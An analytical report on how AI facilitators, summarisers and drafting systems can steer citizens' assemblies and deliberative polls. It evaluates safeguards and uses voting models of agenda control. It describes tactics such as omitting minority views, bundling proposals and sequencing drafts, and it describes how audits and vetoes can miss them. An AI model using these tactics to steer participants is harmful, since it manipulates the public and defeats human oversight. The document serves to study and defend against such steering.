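# Procedural safeguards against steering by AI mediators in citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

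## Where a mediator can influence an assembly or a deliberative poll

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are two ways for public bodies to find out what ordinary residents think about a policy question once they have had time to study it. Both give a random sample of the population balanced information, a chance to question experts, and many hours of discussion in small groups. A mediator is any person or system that moderates, summarises or drafts for a deliberating group. A mediator who runs the live discussion is called a facilitator or moderator. Both methods need a mediator to run the discussions, and an assembly also needs one to help turn them into text. People used to do all of this work, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do some of it.

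Anyone who mediates a discussion can change its result. Steering is a shift in a group's conclusions that comes from the mediator rather than from the participants' own exchange, whether or not anyone intended it. It is often confused with whether participants liked the process or whether the written output was accurate, but neither shows whether steering occurred. A summary can accurately report six points that members made and leave out a seventh. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports that participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, although one version of it cut a charity's share of the payout by 5.5 percentage points and none brought groups significantly closer to agreement. The safeguards that practitioners and researchers propose (stages with no AI, summaries tied to exact quotes, a participant veto with amendments, rival drafts, published prompts,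 independent oversight) act at different stages, so their value depends on where the influence enters.

### How a citizens' assembly runs

In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery learn about an issue, deliberate and agree on recommendations. The OECD counted 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, including smaller formats such as citizens' juries, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes the method. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,000 by July 2026.

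Several parties influence the result before any member speaks. *Before the Assembly*, DemocracyNext's guide for organisers, divides the work among four of them. The commissioner, usually a public authority, funds the assembly, sets the question and promises a response. The operator, which should be independent of the commissioner, recruits the members and facilitates. A content group assembles the evidence, and an oversight group, often a university or another independent body, monitors the process. The operator sends about 10,000 to 30,000 invitations and draws the members from those who accept, so that the group roughly matches the community's demographics. Local assemblies typically have 25 to 40 members, while national ones in Ireland and France have had 100 to 185. Assemblies should meet for at least four full days, and many national ones have taken 15 to 25.

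In the room, members first agree on ground rules, then hear and question experts. They weigh options, mostly at small tables, and draft recommendations, which the tables revise several times. Finally, the whole assembly votes on each one. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold at 75 to 80 per cent support and gives members the final say over the wording. With a threshold that high, a few members who dislike one phrase can defeat a proposal. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

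### How a deliberative poll runs

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?* describes the steps. Pollsters survey a random sample, then invite its members to a weekend of discussion and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, and each group works out questions to put to competing experts and politicians. Then everyone answers the original survey again. The result is the difference between the two surveys, and participants do not seek agreement or write a joint text.

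Opinions can change a lot during a deliberative poll. At one in South Korea in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent.

Steering can therefore appear in different places in the two methods. An assembly produces a text, so steering can affect which recommendations exist, how they are worded and which ones pass. A poll has no draft, so a mediator can steer it only through participants' opinions, and any effect is mixed into the overall shift. The Korean figures don't show how many of the 35 points came from the briefing, the experts, the other participants or the moderators. Where organisers assign people to groups at random, a researcher can compare groups that had different moderators, but not if every group has the same AI.

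### The jobs AI now does, and how each can tilt the result

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts AI's uses into nine types, including transcription, answering participants' questions, live facilitation and "sense-making" (clustering and summarising what people said). The OECD says facilitators should guide the process without supplying content or directing the outcome. This rule is sensible but hard to keep, because each of these jobs involves choices that another mediator might have made differently.

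| Job | How it can tilt the result |
|---|---|
| Timekeeping and turn-taking | Order: the first speaker sets the terms that others answer. Omission: slow speakers lose the floor before they reach their point. |
| Prompting quiet speakers | Emphasis: a prompt that names a topic gives that topic extra minutes. |
| Raising missing arguments | Repetition: one side's neglected points come up again and again, the other side's do not. |
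| Answering questions | Emphasis: one figure leads the answer and the caveat trails behind, or drops out. |
| Summarising tables | Omission: a minority view shrinks to "some concerns" or vanishes. |
| Merging proposals | Wording: two proposals become one that neither set of supporters asked for. |
| Drafting statements | Choice of draft: members see one text out of many possible ones. |

Some tasks that a mediator performs during a discussion can influence it even though they look neutral. In 2021 the Chilean Senate brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare, and a program named Alice allocated the speaking time. Equal time favours people who can make a point quickly, though it is easy to defend, and Chwalisz and colleagues object to software that enforces rigid allocations whatever the speaker's context, emotion or style. A mediator can also say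 so much that a participant who did the same would be dominating the discussion. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports a study in which researchers barred their AI facilitator from recommending anything. It still sent messages throughout a ten-minute discussion, and they were substantially longer than those of human facilitators.

When AI mediators process text, the main worry is that they lose some of what participants said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority stances. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a common temptation to feed the transcripts to a model and present the resulting list of themes to the group as "what you said". One facilitator told them that clustering ideas is the heart of the process. Chwalisz and colleagues are less concerned about the assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg,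 where 40 members deliberated in seven languages. At the end of each day, each member received a summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed and which members were meant to revise.

Drafting gives a mediator the most room for influence. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, drafts group statements. Participants each write down their opinion. One model writes a batch of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Participants see only the winner or the top few, which they rank and criticise before the cycle runs once more. They therefore vote only on drafts that the predicted rankings have already selected.

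### Four sources of steering

A lean at any of these points can have different origins, the least deliberate of which is the model itself. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports using AI in deliberation but lists a bias towards Western cultural values, sycophancy that can amplify extreme views, and under-representation of minority viewpoints. These problems can arise without anyone writing an instruction to cause them, so reading the instructions will not reveal them. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped build a reflection tool for participants, makes the same point in a passage that Chwalisz and colleagues quote: "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects."

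The sponsor can also influence the process through the AI's instructions, which it may write or approve. An instruction such as "keep the discussion to financially realistic options" can look routine even though it rules out a tax rise. Human facilitators take instructions as well, but if a dozen of them get a slanted brief, any of them might object to it or mention it to a journalist.

Suppliers choose the model, the number of drafts and the rule that selects among them, and the sponsor may never see these choices. For the selection rule, a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tested several formulas for combining people's predicted preferences, from one that weighs everyone equally to one that considers only the most dissatisfied participant. Given the same opinions, these two formulas can select different statements. Tessler and colleagues present the rule as a transparent way to decide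 how much weight minorities get, but it is transparent only to people who know which rule is in use.

Finally, participants can manipulate the process. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, found that people can word their submissions to push an AI-written consensus their way, most of all when opinion is finely balanced. Even without such wording, a rule that counts the strength of preferences rewards anyone who exaggerates. This is still steering, although a participant starts it, because the text influences the software without having to persuade the other participants.

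### An invented budget assembly

Suppose a town council has a £6 million gap in next year's budget and asks 50 residents how to close it. A recommendation needs 75 per cent support, which is 38 votes, so any 13 members can block one by withholding their votes. The members sit at seven tables, six with seven people and one with eight, and a single AI system serves all of them. Its choices could change the result at eight points.

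1. On day two a member asks what closing two of the five libraries would save. The system answers £900,000 a year, which is correct. It does not add that redundancy pay and broken leases would eat £400,000 of that in the first year.

2. On day three the system opens the discussion at every table with the options in the order of the council's briefing, libraries at the top and property tax at the bottom. Libraries get forty minutes and tax gets five.

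3. A retired man at table four is explaining why he cannot reach any other branch by bus when his ninety seconds run out. The system turns to a woman who has said little and asks how she would feel about fewer, better libraries. Nobody goes back to the buses.

4. The system mentions, as a point the group has overlooked, that a neighbouring town merged its branches and kept its visitors. It does so at all seven tables. Seven human facilitators would have leaned in different directions, and if their leans were independent, the average across the tables would vary only 1/√7 as much as a single facilitator's, or about 38 per cent. (Real facilitators share a briefing, so the cancelling would be weaker than that.) With one system at every table nothing cancels.

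5. Overnight it summarises the tables. Three people at each table opposed any closure, 21 in all, and each summary reads "general support for consolidation, some concerns about access". At four people out of seven, "general support" is defensible. But 29 supporters fall nine short of the bar, and 21 opponents could block the closures with room to spare. If each of them now believes that hardly anyone agrees with them, nine may go along.

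6. On day four the system merges 52 proposals into 30. "Keep the evening buses" and "Raise parking charges" become "Keep the evening buses by raising parking charges". Say 41 members back the buses and 29 back the charges. If members vote only for a package they like in full, the merged version gets 29 votes at most and fails. On its own, the bus proposal would have passed.

7. On day five it writes sixteen drafts of a recommendation on property tax and displays one. "Raise property tax by 2 per cent" would get 34 votes. "Ask the average household for about £3 a month more" describes the same measure, on an average bill of £1,800, and would get 40.

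8. Last comes the order of the ballot. Once the recommendations that have already passed add up to £6 million, members have little reason to approve anything else that hurts, so whatever the system lists first has the better chance.

The members could catch most of this. They have the final say over the wording, and one of them may well remember that the buses and the parking charges were separate ideas. The unequal speaking time on day three is harder to notice, because no member sees more than one table at a time.

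If the council had run a deliberative poll instead, there would have been no proposals to merge, no draft to pick and no ballot to order. The half-answer about savings, the running order, the ninety-second limit and the remark about the neighbouring town would have remained. Their effect would have appeared in the second survey as a rise in support for closing libraries, combined with the effect of what participants had learned from the experts and each other.

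## Six proposed safeguards and the reasons given for them

In the hypothetical budget assembly, the choices that could change the result ranged from an answer on day two to the order of the final ballot, and no single procedure covers all of them. Academics, think tanks and practitioners have proposed six procedures, mostly since 2025. They often don't say which kind of influence a procedure would stop. That depends on how the procedure works.

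### Human-only phases

A human-only phase is a stage of the process in which no AI moderates, summarises or drafts. Proposals differ over how much of the process it should cover. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models away from formal decisions but let them help people find information and put their views into words beforehand. In an assembly, that would make the final vote human-only, but perhaps few of the earlier stages.

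*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that restricted the AI much more. In 2024, about 70 people in all met in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin to discuss how the EU should handle AI's effect on jobs. They talked face to face, led by human facilitators. To consult the chatbot, a group had to agree on one question, which the facilitator typed in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen for everyone to criticise. In several sessions, having to agree on a question led people to discuss what they wanted to know instead of going straight to solutions. Ohren and colleagues conclude that human facilitation remains essential because an AI can't recognise when confusion is productive or when a disagreement needs further discussion. Their evidence is field notes and debriefs with the facilitators, who had some stake in that conclusion,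 and there was no comparison group.

During a human-only phase, no AI can set the running order, cut a speaker off or raise the same argument at all seven tables. But what the AI did earlier still influences members. If its overnight summary reported "general support for consolidation", the 21 opponents of library closures will arrive the next morning believing they are isolated, whoever chairs the table. The phase is therefore more useful early. If members write down their own proposals and count the support for each before any AI summarises them, they can check later texts against that record. Human moderators have their own leanings too, although rules such as the OECD's against supplying content already restrain them.

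### Quote grounding

Quote grounding requires every claim in a summary to link to participants' exact words. A reader who doubts a claim of "general support" can then look up who gave it and in what terms. Beth Simone Noveck, who develops courses on public engagement for civil servants, proposes five standards for AI that condenses public input in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (August 2026). Two of them, fidelity to what people said and traceability to the underlying evidence, together come close to quote grounding. The other three are preserving disagreement, letting the people represented contest the result, and a clear connection to decisions. Her reason is that any summary determines what an institution ends up knowing.

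Zaghouani (2026) gives the most detailed version in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. It is looser than the strict rule because it links text to whole contributions rather than exact words. Software splits a draft into short clauses, and a model scores how closely each clause matches each contribution. The system then deletes a contribution and regenerates the clause. If the clause barely changes, that contribution probably had little influence on it. A match alone doesn't prove influence, because a model could write a claim first and then find a contribution that said something similar. Zaghouani estimates that the deletion tests add 50 to 60 per cent to the cost.

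Quote grounding governs what is in a summary and does nothing about what is missing. Each table's "general support" could cite four real supporters, and "some concerns about access" could quote the mildest of the three opponents. Every link would work. Zaghouani tries to deal with omission separately, by scoring each candidate draft:

score = α·Endorse + β·Cov + γ·Div − δ·Era

*Endorse* is how much participants are likely to approve of the draft. *Cov* measures how well the draft matches each cluster of opinion in the group, *Div* does the same for minority clusters, with more weight on the important ones, and *Era* is a penalty for leaving out significant criticisms. A cluster counts as covered if one clause closely resembles any one contribution in it, so a draft can get credit for covering a cluster by including only its mildest remark. The erasure penalty would apply to the criticisms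 left out this way only if someone had already flagged them as important.

Whoever sets the four weights also decides how much a minority counts. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on and sign limits on the weights before deliberation starts. He also concedes that traceability in general has a drawback, since people may speak less candidly about sensitive subjects if software can trace every phrase back to them.

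### Participant veto and amendment rounds

A participant veto lets participants reject an AI draft. In an amendment round, they criticise or edit the draft and then judge the revised text. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) wants AI summaries to go back to participants for correction before any decision-maker sees them, and a route of redress for people who think a summary misrepresents them. He imagines a state consultation on healthcare with 15,000 responses in three languages. The summary folds the Spanish responses' emphasis on undocumented residents' access to care into "access and affordability", and turns a real split between rural clinics and urban hospitals into agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Even the organisers can't easily spot these errors, because nobody has a practical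 way to check the tool's work.

Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants intervene a step earlier, by seeing and correcting the Habermas Machine's predictions of their rankings, which serve as their votes. They also suggest that a human facilitator could edit an AI draft before the group sees it, though this gives the facilitator some of the influence.

Under Zaghouani's proposal, each participant can challenge up to three clauses a round, and people from small clusters of opinion can challenge more. A challenge must quote the participant's original contribution and explain the problem in at most 100 words. The system then offers two or three new wordings, and the target is to settle the dispute within four hours. If 20 per cent of active participants object to an output, the organisers must reconsider it. A single facilitator can veto any output but must record a reason. At the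 end, a random subset of participants reviews the text and the whole group votes.

In his worked example, 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 of them care mainly about disabled access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not vehicles that wheelchair users can board. One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks one of three new wordings, and the system logs the change. This is a good outcome, but if the draft had left out disabled access entirely, the 12 would have had no clause to flag under the rule on misleading clauses. They also have less power over the text than a single facilitator, and they could not have forced a reconsideration on their own because that takes 20 per cent of participants, which here is 40 people.

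Zaghouani disagrees with Ohren and colleagues about how fast this process should be. His example finishes within one round without a facilitator's help, and he estimates the system's cost for up to 50,000 participants. Ohren and colleagues deliberately slow people down with what they call "meaningful frictions", because they think people accept smooth AI output too readily. Their worry seems well placed, because a veto is only useful if someone stops to object. Members may let a summary pass if it has already led them to think nobody else shares their view.

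A veto also can't restore an option that nobody drafted. In the budget assembly, if no text on the tax options had reached the ballot, rejecting everything else would have left the £6 million gap open. An amendment round can restore a missing option if members may add their own text as well as comment on the AI's. Both powers are more limited in formal models of voting.

### Rival drafts

Organisers who use rival drafts let participants choose among two or more summaries or statements, so that the mediator does not make the choice. That choice matters a lot in the Habermas Machine. When its developers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the step that predicts rankings and picks a winner contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed.

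The weak point is the variety among the drafts. According to Tessler and colleagues, the original Habermas Machine study only stopped the model from proposing exactly the same statement twice. They now think the set of drafts should roughly mirror the spread of opinion in the group, though single drafts may lean one way or another. They would measure this by converting the texts into numbers that capture their meaning and comparing the results. They admit the measure is imperfect, since good common ground often uses a framing that nobody started with.

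Zaghouani's alternatives differ less, because he wants the system to keep the same sources and vary only the wording. For the property tax, members would usefully see both "raise property tax by 2 per cent" and "about £3 a month more", but not the option of a rise that falls mainly on expensive houses. Drafts that one model writes from one set of instructions may all share its lean, so members would be choosing among three versions of it. Drafts from different models, or from members on each side, would be more independent, but neither Zaghouani nor Tessler and colleagues require them.

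The Habermas Machine is designed to find the statement that the group will endorse most, whereas Zaghouani wants every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the unresolved conflicts. His rule makes it harder for a mediator to steer by overstating agreement, though fewer people may like the resulting text.

### Prompt disclosure

Prompt disclosure means publishing the instructions, model and settings the AI mediator runs on. Weinberg wants the law to require this, because he doesn't trust voluntary disclosure. Organisers would have to document how the tool produces its summaries and publish assessments of its accuracy, in terms that participants can follow as well as technical auditors. He doesn't ask for a full technical explanation of the model.

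Ohren and colleagues tried disclosure in workshops. They listed the chatbot's 30 sources (ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten news articles) and let participants choose among them. Participants in Kraków rejected government sources, while those in Madrid hesitated over the news media. A 30-question quiz also sorted each participant into one of eight types, such as "worker advocate" or "technology skeptic", and the type changed how the AI framed its answers. Online services usually hide such profiling, but the workshops disclosed it, which allowed participants to object. Many said the types were crude and polarising.

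*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) extends disclosure to individual decisions. It describes an AI facilitator that follows a rulebook people can read and cites the rules it applied each time it acts. The paper acknowledges that such agents could steer groups and proposes the rulebook as a way to audit them. This is an improvement on publishing a prompt once. But a rule such as "raise a neglected argument" would permit a remark for either side, so an auditor would have to count how often the facilitator raised each side's arguments.

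Disclosure works best against a sponsor's slanted instruction, such as the one about "financially realistic options", if someone reads the instruction in time to object. It does little about biases that come from the model itself. Enríquez and colleagues make transparency subordinate to other principles for a similar reason, since a manipulative system could be open about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. Weinberg, by contrast, treats the poor legitimacy of automated summaries as fundamentally a transparency problem. Enríquez and colleagues have the better argument on steering, because knowing how a system works doesn't tell participants how much it has changed their views.

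### Independent oversight

Independent oversight is supervision of the mediator by people who answer to neither the sponsor nor the supplier. Weinberg argues for it because, when governments buy software, public bodies with few technical staff write loose specifications, vendors interpret them generously, and the right to audit the algorithm goes unused or is waived. He wants certification like that for electoral technology, with bodies such as the OECD setting minimum requirements. He also proposes barring AI summarisers from public deliberation unless they preserve dissenting and rare contributions about as well as human summarisers do. This test would cover summaries but not live facilitation, and the losses in human summaries would count as acceptable.

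Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a form for outside assessment, the Democratic System Card, with questions on topics including resistance to manipulation and whether outsiders can verify the process. Their sample card for the Habermas Machine records that its robustness is "not fully tested", that someone with a very extreme opinion might influence it more than others do, and that non-participants can't easily audit how it weighs opinions. They also want to separate the organisation that runs a process from the authority that acts on the result. This helps, but the authority usually hires the organisation, which therefore still answers to it. The card also includes questions about external watchdogs, which come closer to independence.

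Ohren and colleagues are sceptical of the usual form of human supervision over AI, in which one person stands in for the whole of society, often has no power to question the system's basic assumptions, and mostly watches for errors and inefficiency. Their alternative, "democracy-in-the-loop", gives the deliberating participants the job of questioning and adjusting the system. Participants can readily judge whether "general support" was a fair description of their own table, but they would struggle to notice that the AI made the same remark at all seven. An auditor with the logs could find that in minutes. The two proposals therefore cover different failures, and an assembly could use both.

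Tessler and colleagues consider much larger groups, where no human could read everything. They would split 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level. They would also use AI critics to help human checkers find flaws in summaries, though a critic built on the same model as the drafter might well miss the same flaws.

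### Legitimacy without control

The main objection to these procedures is that they all produce something to show the public, such as links, a vote or an audit certificate, which could make people trust the result more without reducing the mediator's influence. A sponsor who wants to steer an assembly would then be better off with the safeguard, because opponents would find the result harder to challenge.

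The proponents concede much of this. Zaghouani writes that transparency can become "performative" when institutions add features to an interface and ignore the feedback, and that organisers could game diversity scores or show a flattering selection of source links. Ohren and colleagues warn of an "illusion of influence", in which people interact with a tool but can't see what their input changed. They add that whoever designs the frictions holds power, and that badly designed ones can themselves manipulate. Weinberg fears processes whose outcomes only appear legitimate.

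Zaghouani replies that the safeguards need support from outside the software. He asks for public reports, exit surveys on whether organisers dealt with people's challenges, contracts that fix how the sponsor may use the results, and independent auditors with access to the logs. He thinks nobody should deploy the system where participants have no real influence over the outcome. Ohren and colleagues would make design choices visible and, where possible, let participants change them.

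Ovadya and colleagues propose grading sponsors on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, an authority decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process only informs the authority. At level 2, the output of the process takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance, and at level 3 it is binding. At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to use democratic processes. The AI company Anthropic ran an exercise in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI model. Ovadya and colleagues place it at level 1 at most, because the company had not fixed in advance how it would accept or reject the results. A scale like this exposes organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are.

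It answers a different complaint, though, because the levels measure how much power a sponsor has handed over, not who shaped the conclusions. Making an assembly's decision binding gives any AI steering more effect. Ovadya and colleagues recognize part of this danger, since they warn against moving up the scale when a process is vulnerable to manipulation. Zaghouani's reply is better, but it depends on auditors being able to detect steering, and an exit survey relies on answers from people who may have been steered. Whether a safeguard gives participants any control should be measured.

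### The standard of proof

The most direct measurement is a planted-bias test, an experiment that gives the mediator a known lean and measures how much of it reaches the outcome with and without the safeguard. It needs four conditions, with groups assigned to them at random. These invented figures show support for closing libraries after deliberation:

| | Neutral mediator | Mediator told to favour closures | Effect of the lean |
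|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| Quote grounding | 44% | 53% | 9 points |

The lean moves opinion by 12 points without quote grounding and by 9 with it, so the safeguard stops 3 of the 12 points, or a quarter. Both rows need a neutral mediator for comparison. Comparing only the two leaning conditions would show a gap of 5 points and suggest that the safeguard stops more than 40 per cent of the steering, but 2 of those points appear even when nobody is steering. A good test would also include a mediator that leans the opposite way, and would keep participants and anyone operating the safeguard from knowing which mediator they have.

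Even a well-run test has limits, because a safeguard that catches a lean researchers wrote into a prompt could miss one that a model picked up in training, which may be subtler.

The trial that Zaghouani proposes for his own framework comes close to what is needed, but it could not show whether any safeguard stops a biased mediator from steering, because none of its conditions has a mediator with a known lean. It would assign 150 people to each of five conditions: human moderators, an AI without safeguards, the full framework, and two versions of the framework that each lack one part. It would measure endorsement, perceived legitimacy and how well minority views survive, at an estimated cost of $11,000 to $15,000. His sample size calculation also treats participants as independent of each other, although people who talk together are not. With tables of seven and a correlation of 0.1 between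 tablemates' answers, 150 people would provide about as much information as 94 independent ones.

Few safeguards are likely to have been tested against a deliberately planted bias, so weaker evidence has to count too. The next best evidence is a measured effect on accuracy. A safeguard that makes summaries omit fewer minority views closes one route for steering, although an accurate summary can still mislead through emphasis.

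A measured effect on participants' approval ranks below that. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* found that people who cared more about the outcome were more likely to prefer the style of AI facilitator that had changed how the charity money was allocated. The paper warns against deploying facilitators mainly because participants like them.

Use in practice ranks after approval. It shows that organisers can carry out a procedure and that members will tolerate it. The workshops that Ohren and colleagues ran are evidence of this sort. Argument alone ranks last, and most of the proposals rest on it, including Zaghouani's, which he presents as a framework without results. Argument can still show that a safeguard will fail in a given case, for example because members can't vote for a recommendation that never reached the ballot.

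## What formal models say about vetoes, amendments and rival drafts

A mathematical model can show how far a biased mediator could steer the outcome under a given procedure. Political economists have studied since the 1970s what happens when one party writes the proposals and everyone else can only accept or reject them. More recently, computer scientists have worked out how well a set of AI-written statements must represent a minority. Nearly all these models assume that participants' opinions are fixed, so they apply to a mediator's influence over a text and have little bearing on deliberative polls, which don't produce one.

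### The power of whoever writes the proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a local vote on public spending. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and voters approve or reject it by majority. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. The setter knows these preferences and wants the largest budget that will pass.

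Voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because only the setter may propose one. They can only compare the proposal with the fallback, so a worse fallback lets the setter ask for more. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve one that all of them think costs too much. Most voters can therefore be better off if officials may levy some tax without a vote, since rejecting a proposal then no longer means losing the service. The paper suggests testing the model on Oregon's school districts, where the fallback depended on spending in 1916 and was often zero, but it reports no results.

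The application to a drafting mediator is this report's own. It treats the mediator as the setter, the members as voters whose only power is a veto, and whatever happens after a rejection as the fallback. The assumption that the setter knows what voters want may fit an AI better than it fitted a school superintendent, since an AI may have transcribed the discussion at every table. A less informed mediator would still have to satisfy the median member, who remains decisive in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) even though the proposer doesn't know the committee members' positions.

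### How far a veto lets the mediator go

Suppose five members must choose what percentage of a budget gap the council will close by cutting services, with tax covering the rest. They want 30, 40, 45, 50 and 60. If they reject the draft, the percentage will be 20. The mediator wants 80.

Assume that members dislike a miss equally in either direction. A member whose ideal is *i* accepts a draft *x* if it is no further from *i* than the fallback *q* is. For a draft above the member's ideal, this means

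x − i ≤ i − q, or x ≤ 2i − q.

The highest draft a member will accept is therefore as far above their ideal as the fallback is below it. If the fallback is 20, a member who wants 45 will accept a draft as high as 70, since both are 25 points from 45.

| Member's ideal | Highest draft accepted if the fallback is 20 | Highest draft accepted if the fallback is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 |
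| 45 | 70 | 90 |
| 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 |

Under a majority veto, the mediator needs three of the five votes. With a fallback of 20, three members accept 70 and only two accept anything higher, so the mediator proposes 70 and gets it, 25 points above what the median member wants. If everyone has a veto, the member who wants 30 sets the limit, and the mediator gets 40. If four of the five must agree, which is close to the 75 to 80 per cent that assemblies use, the mediator gets 60. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) also finds that a low threshold helps the proposer, who can aim the proposal at fewer voters whose views are closer to its own.

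If the fallback drops to 0, a majority would accept 90, so the mediator gets the 80 it wanted. It also gets 80 under the four-fifths rule, because the member who wants 40 is indifferent between 80 and the fallback, and a tie counts as a yes. The higher threshold, which seemed to offer decent protection under the earlier fallback, no longer constrains the mediator.

A veto helps even less against a mediator that wants too little change. If the fallback is 20 and the mediator wants 25, it proposes 25, and all five members vote for it because they prefer it to 20. Requiring unanimity therefore doesn't help, and the result is 20 points below the 45 that the median member wanted.

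The fallback is often the easiest thing for organisers to change. If members write and vote on their own text before any AI drafts, and that text stands unless they prefer the AI's, the fallback will probably be near the middle of the group. A majority veto limits the mediator to 50 when the fallback is 40, and no other draft can win a majority when the fallback is 45. Limiting the mediator in this way is a stronger reason for an early human-only phase than having a record for checking later summaries. An assembly that has run out of time and will publish nothing if it rejects the AI's draft is close to the zero fallback.

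These results assume that members dislike deviations in either direction equally. Romer and Rosenthal don't make this assumption, and they show that without it the decisive voter may be someone other than the median and can change as the fallback changes. The limit still exists, but it can't be determined from the median member's ideal.

### Amendments

If any member may propose a different number and a majority chooses between each pair, the result goes back to 45. Four members prefer 45 to a draft of 70. The members who want 30, 40 and 45 prefer it to 50, and those who want 45, 50 and 60 prefer it to 40. No other number beats every alternative. In the final vote, four of the five members prefer 45 to the fallback of 20, which is enough for a four-fifths rule but not for unanimity.

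The voting rule for amendments matters too. If each amendment also needs four votes out of five, the mediator can open with 50 and keep it, because only three members would vote to lower it. An assembly would do better to amend by simple majority and require a supermajority only for the final text.

It also matters who writes the amendment. If members criticise a draft and the AI then rewrites it, the AI still controls what they vote on. For example, if the first draft took position 70 and stands unless a majority prefers the new one, the AI can offer 70 again in different words. Members therefore also need the right to add their own text.

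Free amendment settles on the median only when members are arguing about a single scale. Most assembly questions involve several at once, and majorities can then go round in a circle. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show what a setter can do with this when it makes several proposals in turn, adapting each to the last vote. In their example there are four plans. The setter likes W best, then X, then Y, and Z is the fallback. Three voters rank them as follows:

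- first voter: Z, W, X, Y
- second voter: X, Y, Z, W
- third voter: Y, Z, W, X

Two of the three voters prefer Y to Z, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer W to X. Starting from Z, the setter proposes Y, X and W in that order, and each passes. Yet all three voters prefer Z to W.

Ali and colleagues show that voters who see this coming would still accept the first step, contrary to what earlier theorists thought. If the voters reject Y, the setter still has two proposals left and will end at X, and two of the three prefer W to X. So those two vote for Y, knowing it leads to W. Given enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite if every other option has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds with three or more policy dimensions, at least if people judge a policy by its distance from their ideal. It usually fails with one dimension,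 and in the five-member example extra rounds would leave the result at 70.

Budgets are worse, because a setter can shift costs from one group to another. For these problems, Ali and colleagues give n/(n − q), rounded up, as a number of rounds that is always enough, where n is the number of voters and q the number of votes needed. For an assembly of 50 that requires 38 votes, this is 50/12, which rounds up to five. A setter also gains by bundling a settled question with a disputed one, because this adds a dimension. An AI that merges proposals overnight has many chances to do this.

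In the model, each winning proposal replaces the fallback, so members never vote between W and the original fallback, Z. A simple defence is to put the finished text to a last vote against Z, with no further proposals allowed. W would then lose by three votes to none and X by two to one, so the setter would have to settle for Y. Assemblies that vote on the whole text at the end already have a similar safeguard. Those that approve a revised text each evening and start from it the next day are at risk. Ali and colleagues also find that a deadline helps the setter, who is much weaker in earlier models with no limit on reconsideration. An assembly can't meet forever, but it could keep the right to reopen earlier decisions.

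All this assumes that only the setter may make proposals. Real assemblies usually let members make them too, but that right doesn't change the model much if members have no time to use it.

### Rival drafts

Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would bring the result back to the median. For the five members, part of the answer is that when a majority chooses between two drafts, the one closer to 45 wins, because the median member and everyone on the side away from the losing draft prefer it. The effect of rival drafts therefore depends on how close the nearest one comes to 45.

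If two opposed drafts sit at 70 and 30, the group chooses 30, which is 15 points from 45 instead of 25. If both drafters want to win and can revise, the first moves to 55, the second moves to 40, and they continue to converge on 45. If they can't revise, the group gets the less extreme of two tilted texts, which is an improvement but may still be far from 45.

A biased mediator that writes all the drafts loses no influence by offering several. It can offer 70, 75 and 80, and the members will choose 70. Variety among the drafts matters much more than their number, because a shared lean limits the benefit of having several, even when there is no intention to steer. Suppose that each draft misses 45 by up to 20 points, in a random direction and independently of the others. One draft will be 10 points off on average, and the best of three will be 5 points off. If the drafts instead all lean upward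 by 15 to 25 points because they come from the same model, one draft will be 20 points off on average and the best of three 17.5, and even the best of a thousand will be at least 15 points off.

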